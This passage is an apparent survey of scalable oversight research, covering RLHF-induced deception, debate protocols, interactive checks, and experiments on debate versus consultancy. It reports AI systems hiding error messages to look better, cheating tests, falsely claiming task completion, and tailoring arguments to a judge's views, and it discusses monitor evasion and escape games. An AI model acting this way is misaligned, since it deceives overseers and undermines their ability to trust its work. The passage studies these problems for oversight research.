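The problem in the vault example comes from an imagined reporter. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result about RLHF, assuming that the AI can see everything relevant and the person rating it sees only part.

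In the paper's main example, an assistant has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general programs on graphics cards. The person sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that discards error messages, so the log won't show a failed CUDA installation. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the person can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. If the person thinks a hidden error is unlikely, RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors. In experiments with a simulated person, the assistant stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

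The theory compares two quantities. J is the average true value of what the assistant does, by the person's own standards. J_obs is the average value the person would assign after seeing only the log. RLHF maximises J_obs. The two can differ because the person sometimes overestimates the work, by an average amount E⁺, and sometimes underestimates it, by an average amount E⁻:

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

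Suppose the best possible assistant has a true value of 10 but looks like an 8, and the assistant that RLHF produces has a true value of 7 but looks like a 9. The left side of the equation, apparent value minus true value, rises from −2 to +2, so E⁺ must have gone up, E⁻ must have gone down, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the person now overestimates the work more. They call a fall in E⁻ overjustification, because the assistant has given up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. In the software example, an assistant whose user distrusts short logs will print long ones that the user doesn't want to read.

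According to the theorem, at least one of these must happen whenever the assistant that scores best under RLHF is worse than the truly best one and the truly best one doesn't look best to the person. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that people choose between logs sensibly but with some randomness, based on what they believe happened. Real people are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

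Lang and colleagues show that taking those blind spots into account can fail to fix the problem, even if the overseer knows exactly what the person would believe after every log and has unlimited ratings. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the overseer can learn from the ratings only the average value the person places on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. An extremely high value for success with error messages switched off and a correspondingly low value for success with them left on would fit every rating, and an assistant trained on those values would keep suppressing errors.

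They tried the repair in four small simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while the version that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three, though they say one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the ratings left too much undetermined. They also prove that if the ratings determine the person's values, a small mistake about the person's beliefs causes only a small mistake about those values.

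### Crediting the behaviour the person thought they saw

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop this repair into a general proposal. They start from a real case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed on video to be holding it, so people approved. An overseer who knew that these people believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping the ball rather than to hovering in front of it.

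Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. The true value of a behaviour is the sum, over all features, of how strongly each is present times how much the person likes it. The person's feedback is the same sum, but it uses how strongly they believe each feature is present.

Suppose someone watches two videos and scores them (the numbers here are invented). In the first, she believes the hand grasped the ball, and she gives it 5 points. In the second, she believes the hand grasped the ball and scratched the table, and she gives it 2. So a grasp is worth 5 to her and a scratch is worth −3. But the hand in the second video scratched the table and never touched the ball. Ordinary RLHF would give that behaviour 2 points, but the corrected value is −3.

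The correction works here because her beliefs about the two videos let the overseer value the grasp and the scratch separately. If she had rated only the second video, the overseer would know that a grasp and a scratch together are worth 2, which fits values of 5 and −3 but also −3 and 5. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs about all the videos, taken together, cover every combination of features that can really occur. The beliefs can be false, as long as they are varied enough and the overseer knows what they are.

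No overseer has a complete list of the features that a person cares about. Lang and Forré show that an approximate model can be good enough if a linear formula converts its features into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large general-purpose AI systems, but the idea is preliminary and they report no experiments on it.

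The overseer needs to know both what happened and what the person believed. Nobody could have worked out the −3 without knowing that the hand missed the ball. In a simulation, the software can supply that fact. On tasks that no one can check, the overseer would have to get such facts from the AI, which is the same problem as in the vault example.

### A judge who is wrong about a few questions

Irving proposed a different repair in 2025. The overseer in his protocol only needs to know that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a known distribution μ. It doesn't need to know what the judge believes or which questions the judge gets wrong.

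In the protocol, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob tries to show that it is false. Their debate ends in small questions for the judge. Beforehand, Bob chooses a rule that marks some questions as rejected, at most a fraction ε of the questions in μ. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Bob can overrule the judge's answers without proving them wrong. If the judge's errors make up at most 1% of μ and Bob may mark 1%, he can mark all of them, and any false claim that relies on them will fail. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument that still works after Bob has overruled whichever 1% he chooses. If her case for the safety of a bridge rests on a single question about one bolt, Bob will mark that question and win. If she has several independent lines of support and he can't mark them all, she wins. With unlimited computing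 power on both sides, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

Bob can't write out a verdict on every possible question, so the protocol has developers copy him when the debate starts and ask the copy whether it would reject a given question. They reset the copy after each answer so that it can't adapt to the debate, and test it on random questions from μ to check that it doesn't reject too many. Bob would still need to think through a great deal before being copied, which may be very hard.

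Choosing μ, the mixture of questions, is harder. It could be the mixture people ordinarily meet or the one trained debaters produce, and the two may be completely different.

Suppose the judge gets 100 of 10,000 ordinary questions wrong, an error rate of 1%. In ordinary debate, an Alice trained to win could learn to build every argument on those 100 questions. The judge would then be wrong on 100% of the questions that come up, despite being no worse at answering than before.

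If developers measure Bob's limit on the 10,000 ordinary questions, he can mark all 100 and stop a dishonest Alice. But he could also mark 100 questions on a narrow subject and defeat an honest Alice who needs them. If developers measure the limit on the questions that debaters ask, Bob can mark only one in a hundred, and the assumption that the judge is wrong on at most 1% is false. Developers can at least collect the debaters' questions from the transcripts, whereas they may not know the natural mixture of questions. In either case, they have to assume the error rate.

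Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how an experiment could verify ε when many of the questions have no known correct answer to compare the judge with. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams of experts with more time, and use those answers to estimate the judge's error rate. This also requires knowing μ, which he admitted was hard. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the system stops making progress on the task they care about, then lower it a little. He didn't think much of this option, which sets ε by what the system can still achieve, without evidence of how often the judge is wrong.

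Another objection replaces the judge with a hypothetical infallible device that determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops. If Bob can choose his rule after hearing the claim, he can reject every question relevant to that program, because those questions are a tiny fraction of the questions about all possible programs. Alice then loses even though she and the device are both right, unless she can prove her claim without the device.

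### Checks with a known chance of catching an error

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a person reviews a single AI's claim through a series of small checks. Each passed check adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. The person rejects it if any check fails or time runs out. The paper's mathematics puts a limit on each check instead of on the judge as a whole.

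For example, suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all J of its requirements, and a person checks one requirement chosen at random. If the schedule breaks any of them, the check will find a broken one with probability at least 1/J. The AI can know everything about the person and still not know which requirement they will pick.

The guarantees allow for human mistakes. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most a chosen level, δ, whatever the AI does. The probability of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the checks, of the chance that the AI answers adequately and the person checks correctly. Each extra check makes it more likely that the person will catch a false claim, but also that they will reject a true one by mistake.

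In an invented example, δ is 5%, the person makes a mistake on at most 1% of checks, and the AI always answers adequately. If there are five requirements, a bad schedule passes each check at most 81% of the time (80% because the person may pick a requirement that it meets, plus 1% for mistakes). Requiring 15 passed checks keeps the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5% and gives a good schedule at least an 86% chance of passing. With 20 requirements, the person needs 74 passed checks, and the guarantee for a good schedule drops to about 48%, or lower if the person gets tired and makes more mistakes.

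The 1% has to hold whatever the AI does. If this person regularly misreads times written on a 24-hour clock, an AI that has learned this can put every conflict in times written that way, and the error rate on the checks that matter could be far higher. Random checking stops the AI from predicting what the person will look at, but not what the person will misread. Many questions also have no list of requirements to pick from. The paper's simulations used a second language model as the checker instead of a person, so they don't measure how reliably people carry out such checks.

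### The errors that are left after training

Any limit on how often people are wrong must still hold after training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a reason to doubt that it will for AI agents that do AI safety research. The argument doesn't require the agents to be scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent's early work contains 100 errors. Eighty are of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 are of a kind that they catch 10% of the time. Training on the reviewers' verdicts removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, which leaves eight of the first kind and 18 of the second. The work now has 26 errors instead of 100, but reviewers would have caught 74% of the original errors and will catch only about 35% of those that remain. Measuring the reviewers' error rate before training, or on human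 work, would therefore make them look much more reliable than they are on the trained agent's work.

Agents may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, and a reviewer may not check for it.

Some evidence suggests that current models cheat or falsely claim success when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. But developers caught these cases, so the rates don't measure how many errors escape review.

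In most sciences, later work corrects the errors that reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity persuaded physicists to abandon the idea. But a wrong conclusion about the safety of a powerful AI could lead a company to deploy it, and people might notice the mistake too late to correct it.

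Reviewers can also go wrong when no single study contains a mistake. Suppose ten experiments each suggest that a new AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If they all rely on the same measure of honesty, and mislead only when that measure is flawed, the chance is 10%. A reviewer who treats them as independent will be far too confident, and an opposing debater will have no false step to point out in any of the experiments. Existing forms of debate have no good way to handle this problem.

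## Experiments comparing debate with a single adviser

The theory of debate describes what should happen once debaters have learned to win. But in most experiments, researchers pay people or prompt language models to argue before a judge, without training them on that judge's verdicts. These experiments can show whether two opposing debaters help a judge more than one adviser or no help. The results depend heavily on what information the judge can't see.

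### Two early failures

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to argue for true and false answers to questions about long stories. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three excerpts from the story. 194 crowd workers chose between the two answers. They could look through the whole story but had only 90 seconds.

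Seeing both sides' excerpts improved the workers' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. On about half of the questions, the workers got 68.0% right with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw the excerpts, and 71.7% when they saw the excerpts and the arguments. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added rebuttals, because the writers in the team's earlier experiment had not responded to each other. Ten writers rebutted the arguments from that experiment. The 16 judges, the better-performing half of a pilot group, had five minutes for each judgment. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the excerpts, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% after reading the rebuttals. These differences were not statistically significant.

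The judges in both experiments could look things up, and the comparison group already had the evidence each side had picked out, so the results provide little evidence about judges who can't check the source. But they show one way an honest explanation can fail to reach a judge. Of the 91 crowd workers who answered a survey after the first experiment, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading, so they got nothing from the honest arguments either.

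### People arguing before people

Michael and colleagues had 19 participants serve as both debaters and judges, and hid the story from the judge. Judges were right in 84% of debates between human debaters and 74% of consultancies with a human consultant, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers put the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions had doubtful answers. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for consultancies.

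When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. Human consultants defending a false answer persuaded the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended a false answer (87%) than when it defended the true one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a badly executed lie but may still suspect one when they find none.

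These figures allow a rough calculation of the truth advantage:

| Who argued | Accuracy in consultancy | Accuracy in debate | Truth advantage in consultancy | Truth advantage in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 78% | +61 points | +56 points |
| People | 74% | 84% | about +48 points | +68 points |

For GPT-4 in consultancy, the gap between the two acceptance rates is 74 − 13 = 61 percentage points. The figure for human consultants assumes that half of them were defending the true answer. In debate, the two rates add up to 100%, so the gap for human debaters is 84 − 16 = 68 points.

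Replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human arguers made the truth advantage smaller in consultancy and larger in debate, as the hopeful view of debate predicts. But GPT-4 was worse at more than persuasion. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it often repeated quotations. Each cell of the table also includes only 76 to 154 sessions, and judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between GPT-4 and human arguers in either format.

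The researchers then read about 25 sessions of each kind in which the judge had chosen wrongly. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

Debates failed for other reasons. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence or used it badly. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge stopped after a single round, before either side could rebut the other. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to omit or misuse evidence less often, and better consultants to hide it more effectively. They also acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve, and that the dishonest debaters in their experiment may have missed strategies that would have fooled the judge.

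In 91% of the debates, the judges initially assigned each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so the study doesn't cover judges with strong prior views.

### Weaker AI judges, with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues used language models as judges and tried many more kinds of question. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and four models of varying strength judged it on nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see. In another five, including maths, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same material as the debaters, whose only advantage was that they might know more or reason better. The last task used questions with images that everyone could see.

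Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. That is a low bar, because the experimenters made the consultant defend a false answer half the time. A harder test is whether a judge does better with a debate than by answering alone:

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference |
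| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, every judge did better when it could read the article itself. On the task with images, debate made no significant difference.

When the article is hidden, debaters can give the judge certified quotations that it can't get any other way. A judge can use these without following much of an argument. When nothing is hidden, the judge has to follow reasoning that it may not be able to produce alone. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often explained the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge didn't use the explanation.

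The team also tested open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers. The consultant's answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images. The judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong, so the truth advantage was close to zero.

In the study's version of open debate, one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent has to defend the other. Judges were a little less accurate than in open consultancy when the first debater was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Open consultancy still gave higher overall accuracy on the tasks with a hidden article, because its consultant was usually right.

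Kenton and colleagues selected existing transcripts in which the model's assigned answer matched the one it gave when asked directly, so the AI never chose a side in these tests. The questions the model got wrong were probably harder than average, which may partly explain why judges had trouble with them.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, looks more closely at the case where nothing is hidden. One AI, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. A second AI, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, is the same setup without the critic.

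The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, but not the test cases or correct grid used to determine whether the solution was right.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge who agrees with everything. For verdicts of "correct", F1 is

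2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Here a hit is a correct solution that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution that it accepts, and a miss is a correct solution that it rejects. F1 for "incorrect" verdicts uses the same formula with correct and wrong, and accept and reject, swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores.

Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them has 80% accuracy, but its F1 score is 0.89 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.44. A second judge accepts 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Its accuracy is only slightly better, at 84%, but its F1 scores are 0.90 and 0.60, so its macro-F1 is 0.75.

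Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger arguing model with a weaker judge. Each pair of figures gives consultancy first and debate second:

| Arguing model | Judge | Task | Judge accuracy | Change in macro-F1 | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 81%, 88% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 81%, 92% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
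| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 70%, 81% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 82%, 83% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 76%, 78% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are not statistically significant. The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt, so the gains for the three successful pairings range from about 7 to 16 points.

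In those pairings, judges mainly became less likely to accept wrong solutions. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, for example, the share of all verdicts that accepted a wrong solution fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. Accepting wrong solutions matters most in training, where it rewards the AI for producing them.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better at recognising correct solutions than a judge who sees only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the pairing with Qwen3-4B. All the arguing models were better at checking solutions than at solving problems, so comparing the two abilities does not predict whether debate succeeds.

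The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection instead of summarising it as one side's opinion. In one programming task, the program had to build a tree, a set of points that branch out from a single root. A point's size is the number of points in the branch that starts there, including itself, and the sizes had to add up to a requested total. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program accepted a request for 3. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, worked through the sample cases and approved the program. When the critic pointed out the minimum, the judge worked through a new case, found the error and rejected the program.

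The gpt-oss judge missed a similar chance on another task. The critic correctly warned that the program failed when the input was zero. The judge then wrote a table of checks that wrongly described the program as having a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. Debates scored about the same with and without the later rebuttals, so one independent criticism was enough. A second consultant did not provide the same benefit as a critic. In a preliminary test on code, adding a second consultant made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B's score and lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points.

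The critic also helped less when the judge was stronger. When the researchers replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model that was doing the arguing, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy and stayed at about 0.84 under debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3.

The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive but thin. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether either one alone is enough. The judges in the successful pairings scored within three points of their critics. A judge that simply copied its critic would do about as well, but would have no defence against a dishonest one. The evidence that these judges did more than copy comes from another language model, Claude Opus, which read transcripts and labelled what each judge had done, and nobody compared its labels with a person's.

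### When the overseer falls further behind

In the experiment with Qwen, narrowing the gap between the judge and the arguing model made debate less useful. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight changes as the gap grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. One was debate, in which the judge is the overseer and the debaters are its opponents. The others were Mafia, in which players try to find a liar among them; a search for malicious code hidden in a program; and a role-play in which a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping.

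Each model gets two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The chance that the overseer wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

These ratings measure skill at one game, so the same gap in general ability can produce a large or small gap in game ratings, depending on the game. The researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, to measure general ability. In debates over common misconceptions, judges' game ratings rose with their general ability, but debaters' game ratings stayed flat, so stronger debaters were no better at defeating a given judge. In the game with malicious code, opponents gained more from general ability than overseers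 did, mostly because stronger models more often wrote malicious code that worked.

Developers could also close a large gap in stages, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, but the game favours overseers enough that their game ratings are equal. Suppose also that each point of general ability adds one point to both kinds of game rating. Overseeing the final system directly then works 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each stage works 76% of the time, so both stages work 58% of the time. With four stages, the chance that all of them work drops to about 52%, because more stages can fail.

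For a real gap of 400 points, and using the best number of stages, Engels and colleagues estimate success rates of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for the escape game. The rates fall further when the system to be overseen is stronger. The debate estimate assumes that the debaters oppose each other, and doesn't account for the possibility that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

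### What debaters who never adapt can't show

None of the AI debaters in these experiments learned from a judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues' experiment came closest to modeling the judge. In it, Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote four versions of each speech and chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This seems to have made the debater more persuasive, but it did not significantly change judge accuracy. The model had no record of what that judge had accepted before, so it relied on its general idea of what persuades.

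Training on verdicts would supply that information. In the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, for example, workers were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. The arguments for true answers were no longer than those for false ones, so length didn't indicate which answer was true. A debater trained on these workers' choices could learn to write at length, which would help honest and dishonest debaters about equally. But a proposer trained on the gpt-oss judge might also learn to describe safeguards its program doesn't have, if the judge often accepts such claims without checking, and this would help only in defending a bad program.

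Training could also improve honest explanations. Honest human debaters failed to make good use of evidence in almost half of the debates that judges got wrong, and practice might teach them which passage a judge needs to see. An experiment with fixed debaters can't show which side would gain more from training. High judge accuracy may mean that the truth is easier to defend, or only that nobody has yet found the lies that would work on this judge.

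This is harder to interpret because developers had already trained the models to be honest, which may be why GPT-4 was so bad at lying. A model with less of that training, or one rewarded for successful lies, might lie much better.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, the human debaters could adapt to the judge because they saw the judge's comments and stated probabilities during the debate and had experience of judging. This may partly explain why dishonest human consultants succeeded 40% of the time, but the study did not separate the effect of adapting from that of general skill at arguing.

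Kenton and colleagues point out that the theoretical guarantees for debate apply only after training on the judge's signal has converged. Testing the effects of adaptation therefore requires debaters whose arguments change in response to a judge's verdicts, as in Khan and colleagues' work and in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

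## Experiments on judges' prior beliefs and biases

Nearly all the judges in the experiments by Michael and colleagues started out undecided. Researchers have since studied judges who already have opinions, and have tested how giving one debater a rhetorical trick affects the verdict.

### Taking the judge's side

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether a model would abandon its own view to match its judge's. They collected 300 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times for their view on each. They then reworded the questions, asked again, and dropped every question on which any model's view changed with the wording, which left 145.

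Each question came with a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. One model, for example, put doing one's duty above punishing wrongdoers, so its judge was vindictive and liked vigilante justice. The model read the description and chose which side to defend. Models tended to choose the judge's side over their own, both when they would face an opponent and when they would argue alone.

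Arguing for the side the judge already favored was a sensible choice, because the models' task was to persuade the judge. But an AI that learned to do this in training would tell each judge what the judge already thought, much as a human simulator would. Debate would not necessarily prevent this. The opponent had to take the opposite side in this experiment, but the original debate proposal allows both debaters to give the same answer, so both could choose the judge's.

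The debates can't show whether matching the judge helps a model win, because the researchers told the actual judge, a weaker model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, to be objective instead of playing the person described. Models persuaded Haiku more often when they argued for their own view than when they argued against it. But when GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written on the same question, it rated the ones against the model's own view higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

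Carro and colleagues say the first of these results supports the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Another explanation is that Haiku may share many of the debaters' moral views, since developers train these models on similar text and towards similar behaviour. A model arguing for its own view would then often be arguing for Haiku's too, and would win because of the judge's belief bias. This would also explain how the better-written arguments could lose. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't measure a truth advantage.

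### Judges who start out wrong

Testing whether debate corrects a mistaken judge requires questions that have known answers but on which people hold opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the pandemic and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence level, went through three rounds with GPT-4o debaters or a GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The judge could question the AI systems, which had reference sources to cite.

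Judge accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in consultancies. Final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 points among sceptics. The difference among sceptics was not statistically significant (p = 0.2, although a caption in the paper gives p < 0.01).

Rahman and colleagues also split their consultancy results by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge at the start. Combining those groups gives the truth advantage:

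| Judges | Accepted a consultant arguing for the truth | Accepted a consultant arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage in consultancy | Truth advantage in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% | +15 points | +42 points |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% | +29 points | +38 points |
| All | 84% | 63% | +21 points | +40 points |

Consultancy did the most damage to judges who were initially right. In 76 sessions, a consultant argued for the false answer to a mainstream judge who had started with the correct one, and the judge switched in 46. Sceptics in the same position switched in 25 of 64 sessions. They may have been warier of an adviser who cited official sources, but nobody tested this.

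Debate helped mostly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges who were confidently wrong. Judges who began with at least 70% confidence in a wrong answer switched to the right one in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

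Judges also had a better sense of when they were right after debates than after consultancies, in which they talked to a single adviser. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. The consultancy score was worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 50% confidence.

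Before any debate, sceptics got 62.0% of claims right and mainstream judges 64.2%, so the groups' general opinions hardly affected their accuracy on particular claims. This makes the study a weaker test of entrenched error than might be expected from how it recruited judges.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, designed their questions so that a wrong general belief would lead to wrong answers on particular questions. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and wrote ten questions on each. For example, a judge first says whether people have ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The judge then chooses whether, in the 1970s, the American government banned supersonic passenger flights or paid for some research and gave up because the idea was not viable. Someone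 who thinks that supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the two accounts, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In one debate, the honest debater opened by pointing out that Concorde was carrying passengers by 1976. Its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. The judge had no source to check this against.

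Of 92 people who judged a debate, 41.3% were right beforehand and 57.6% afterwards (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched from the false answer to the true one, and four did the reverse. Accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4% among people who began with the wrong general belief and from 61.7% to 70.2% among those who began with the right one, though neither increase is statistically significant on its own. Among the 80 people who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

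Part of the contrast arises because the debate group happened to start ten points lower and had more room to improve. On final accuracy alone, 53 of 92 judges were correct after debate, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy. A gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the formats worked equally well. The result is more convincing alongside those of Michael and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues, who also found that people judge better after a debate than after a consultancy with an assigned side.

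Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. Participants got 58.4% right, compared with 50.6% on the first question before the debate. The comparison with guessing gives p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests. The researchers argue that this final accuracy is almost the same as in the ordinary debates, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is compatible with both complete transfer and none.

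The debaters did not know what their judges believed, so the experiment tests debate when neither side has much of a model of the judge. If the honest debater had known that a judge doubted supersonic flight, it could have used all three turns to discuss Concorde. Its opponent could have prepared a better excuse with the same knowledge.

### AI judges with borrowed beliefs

Human judges are expensive, so researchers have tried giving AI judges human beliefs. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges adopt personas that combined a person's demographic details with views on COVID-19. After debates, these judges got 78.5% of answers right, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. The team also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

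They read this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI. That may be right, but an AI judge that beats the people it imitates evidently doesn't make the same mistakes they do. Debaters trained against it could learn to exploit errors that people don't make, and developers who tested debaters on it could miss tricks that work on people.

Carro and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2026. Their AI judges already knew most of the answers, so the researchers used an instruction to give each judge either the true general view or the false one. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate:

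| AI judge | No belief given | Given the true view | Given the false view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 → 79 | 91 → 93 | 13 → 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 90 | 86 → 99 | 17 → 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 → 91 | 97 → 100 | 4 → 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 → 96 | 99 → 100 | 6 → 8 |

Debate pushed Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 further towards whichever view they were given. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes corrected itself, but it was still wrong four times out of five when it started from the false view. When the models were given no belief, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. The small open models did even worse, and Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of guessing.

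Consultancy had the opposite effect on Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 dropped from 92% to 75% when it started from the true view and rose from 11% to 21% when it started from the false one, as we would expect if it partly deferred to the consultant.

It is unclear how much these results reflect the judge's beliefs. The instruction told the judge to answer from its assigned point of view but to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept the false view may have been following the first part of the instruction. When the judge was assigned no belief, it had little left to learn from the debate. This fits the finding by Elasky and colleagues that debate helps only when the critic knows better than the judge.

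### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

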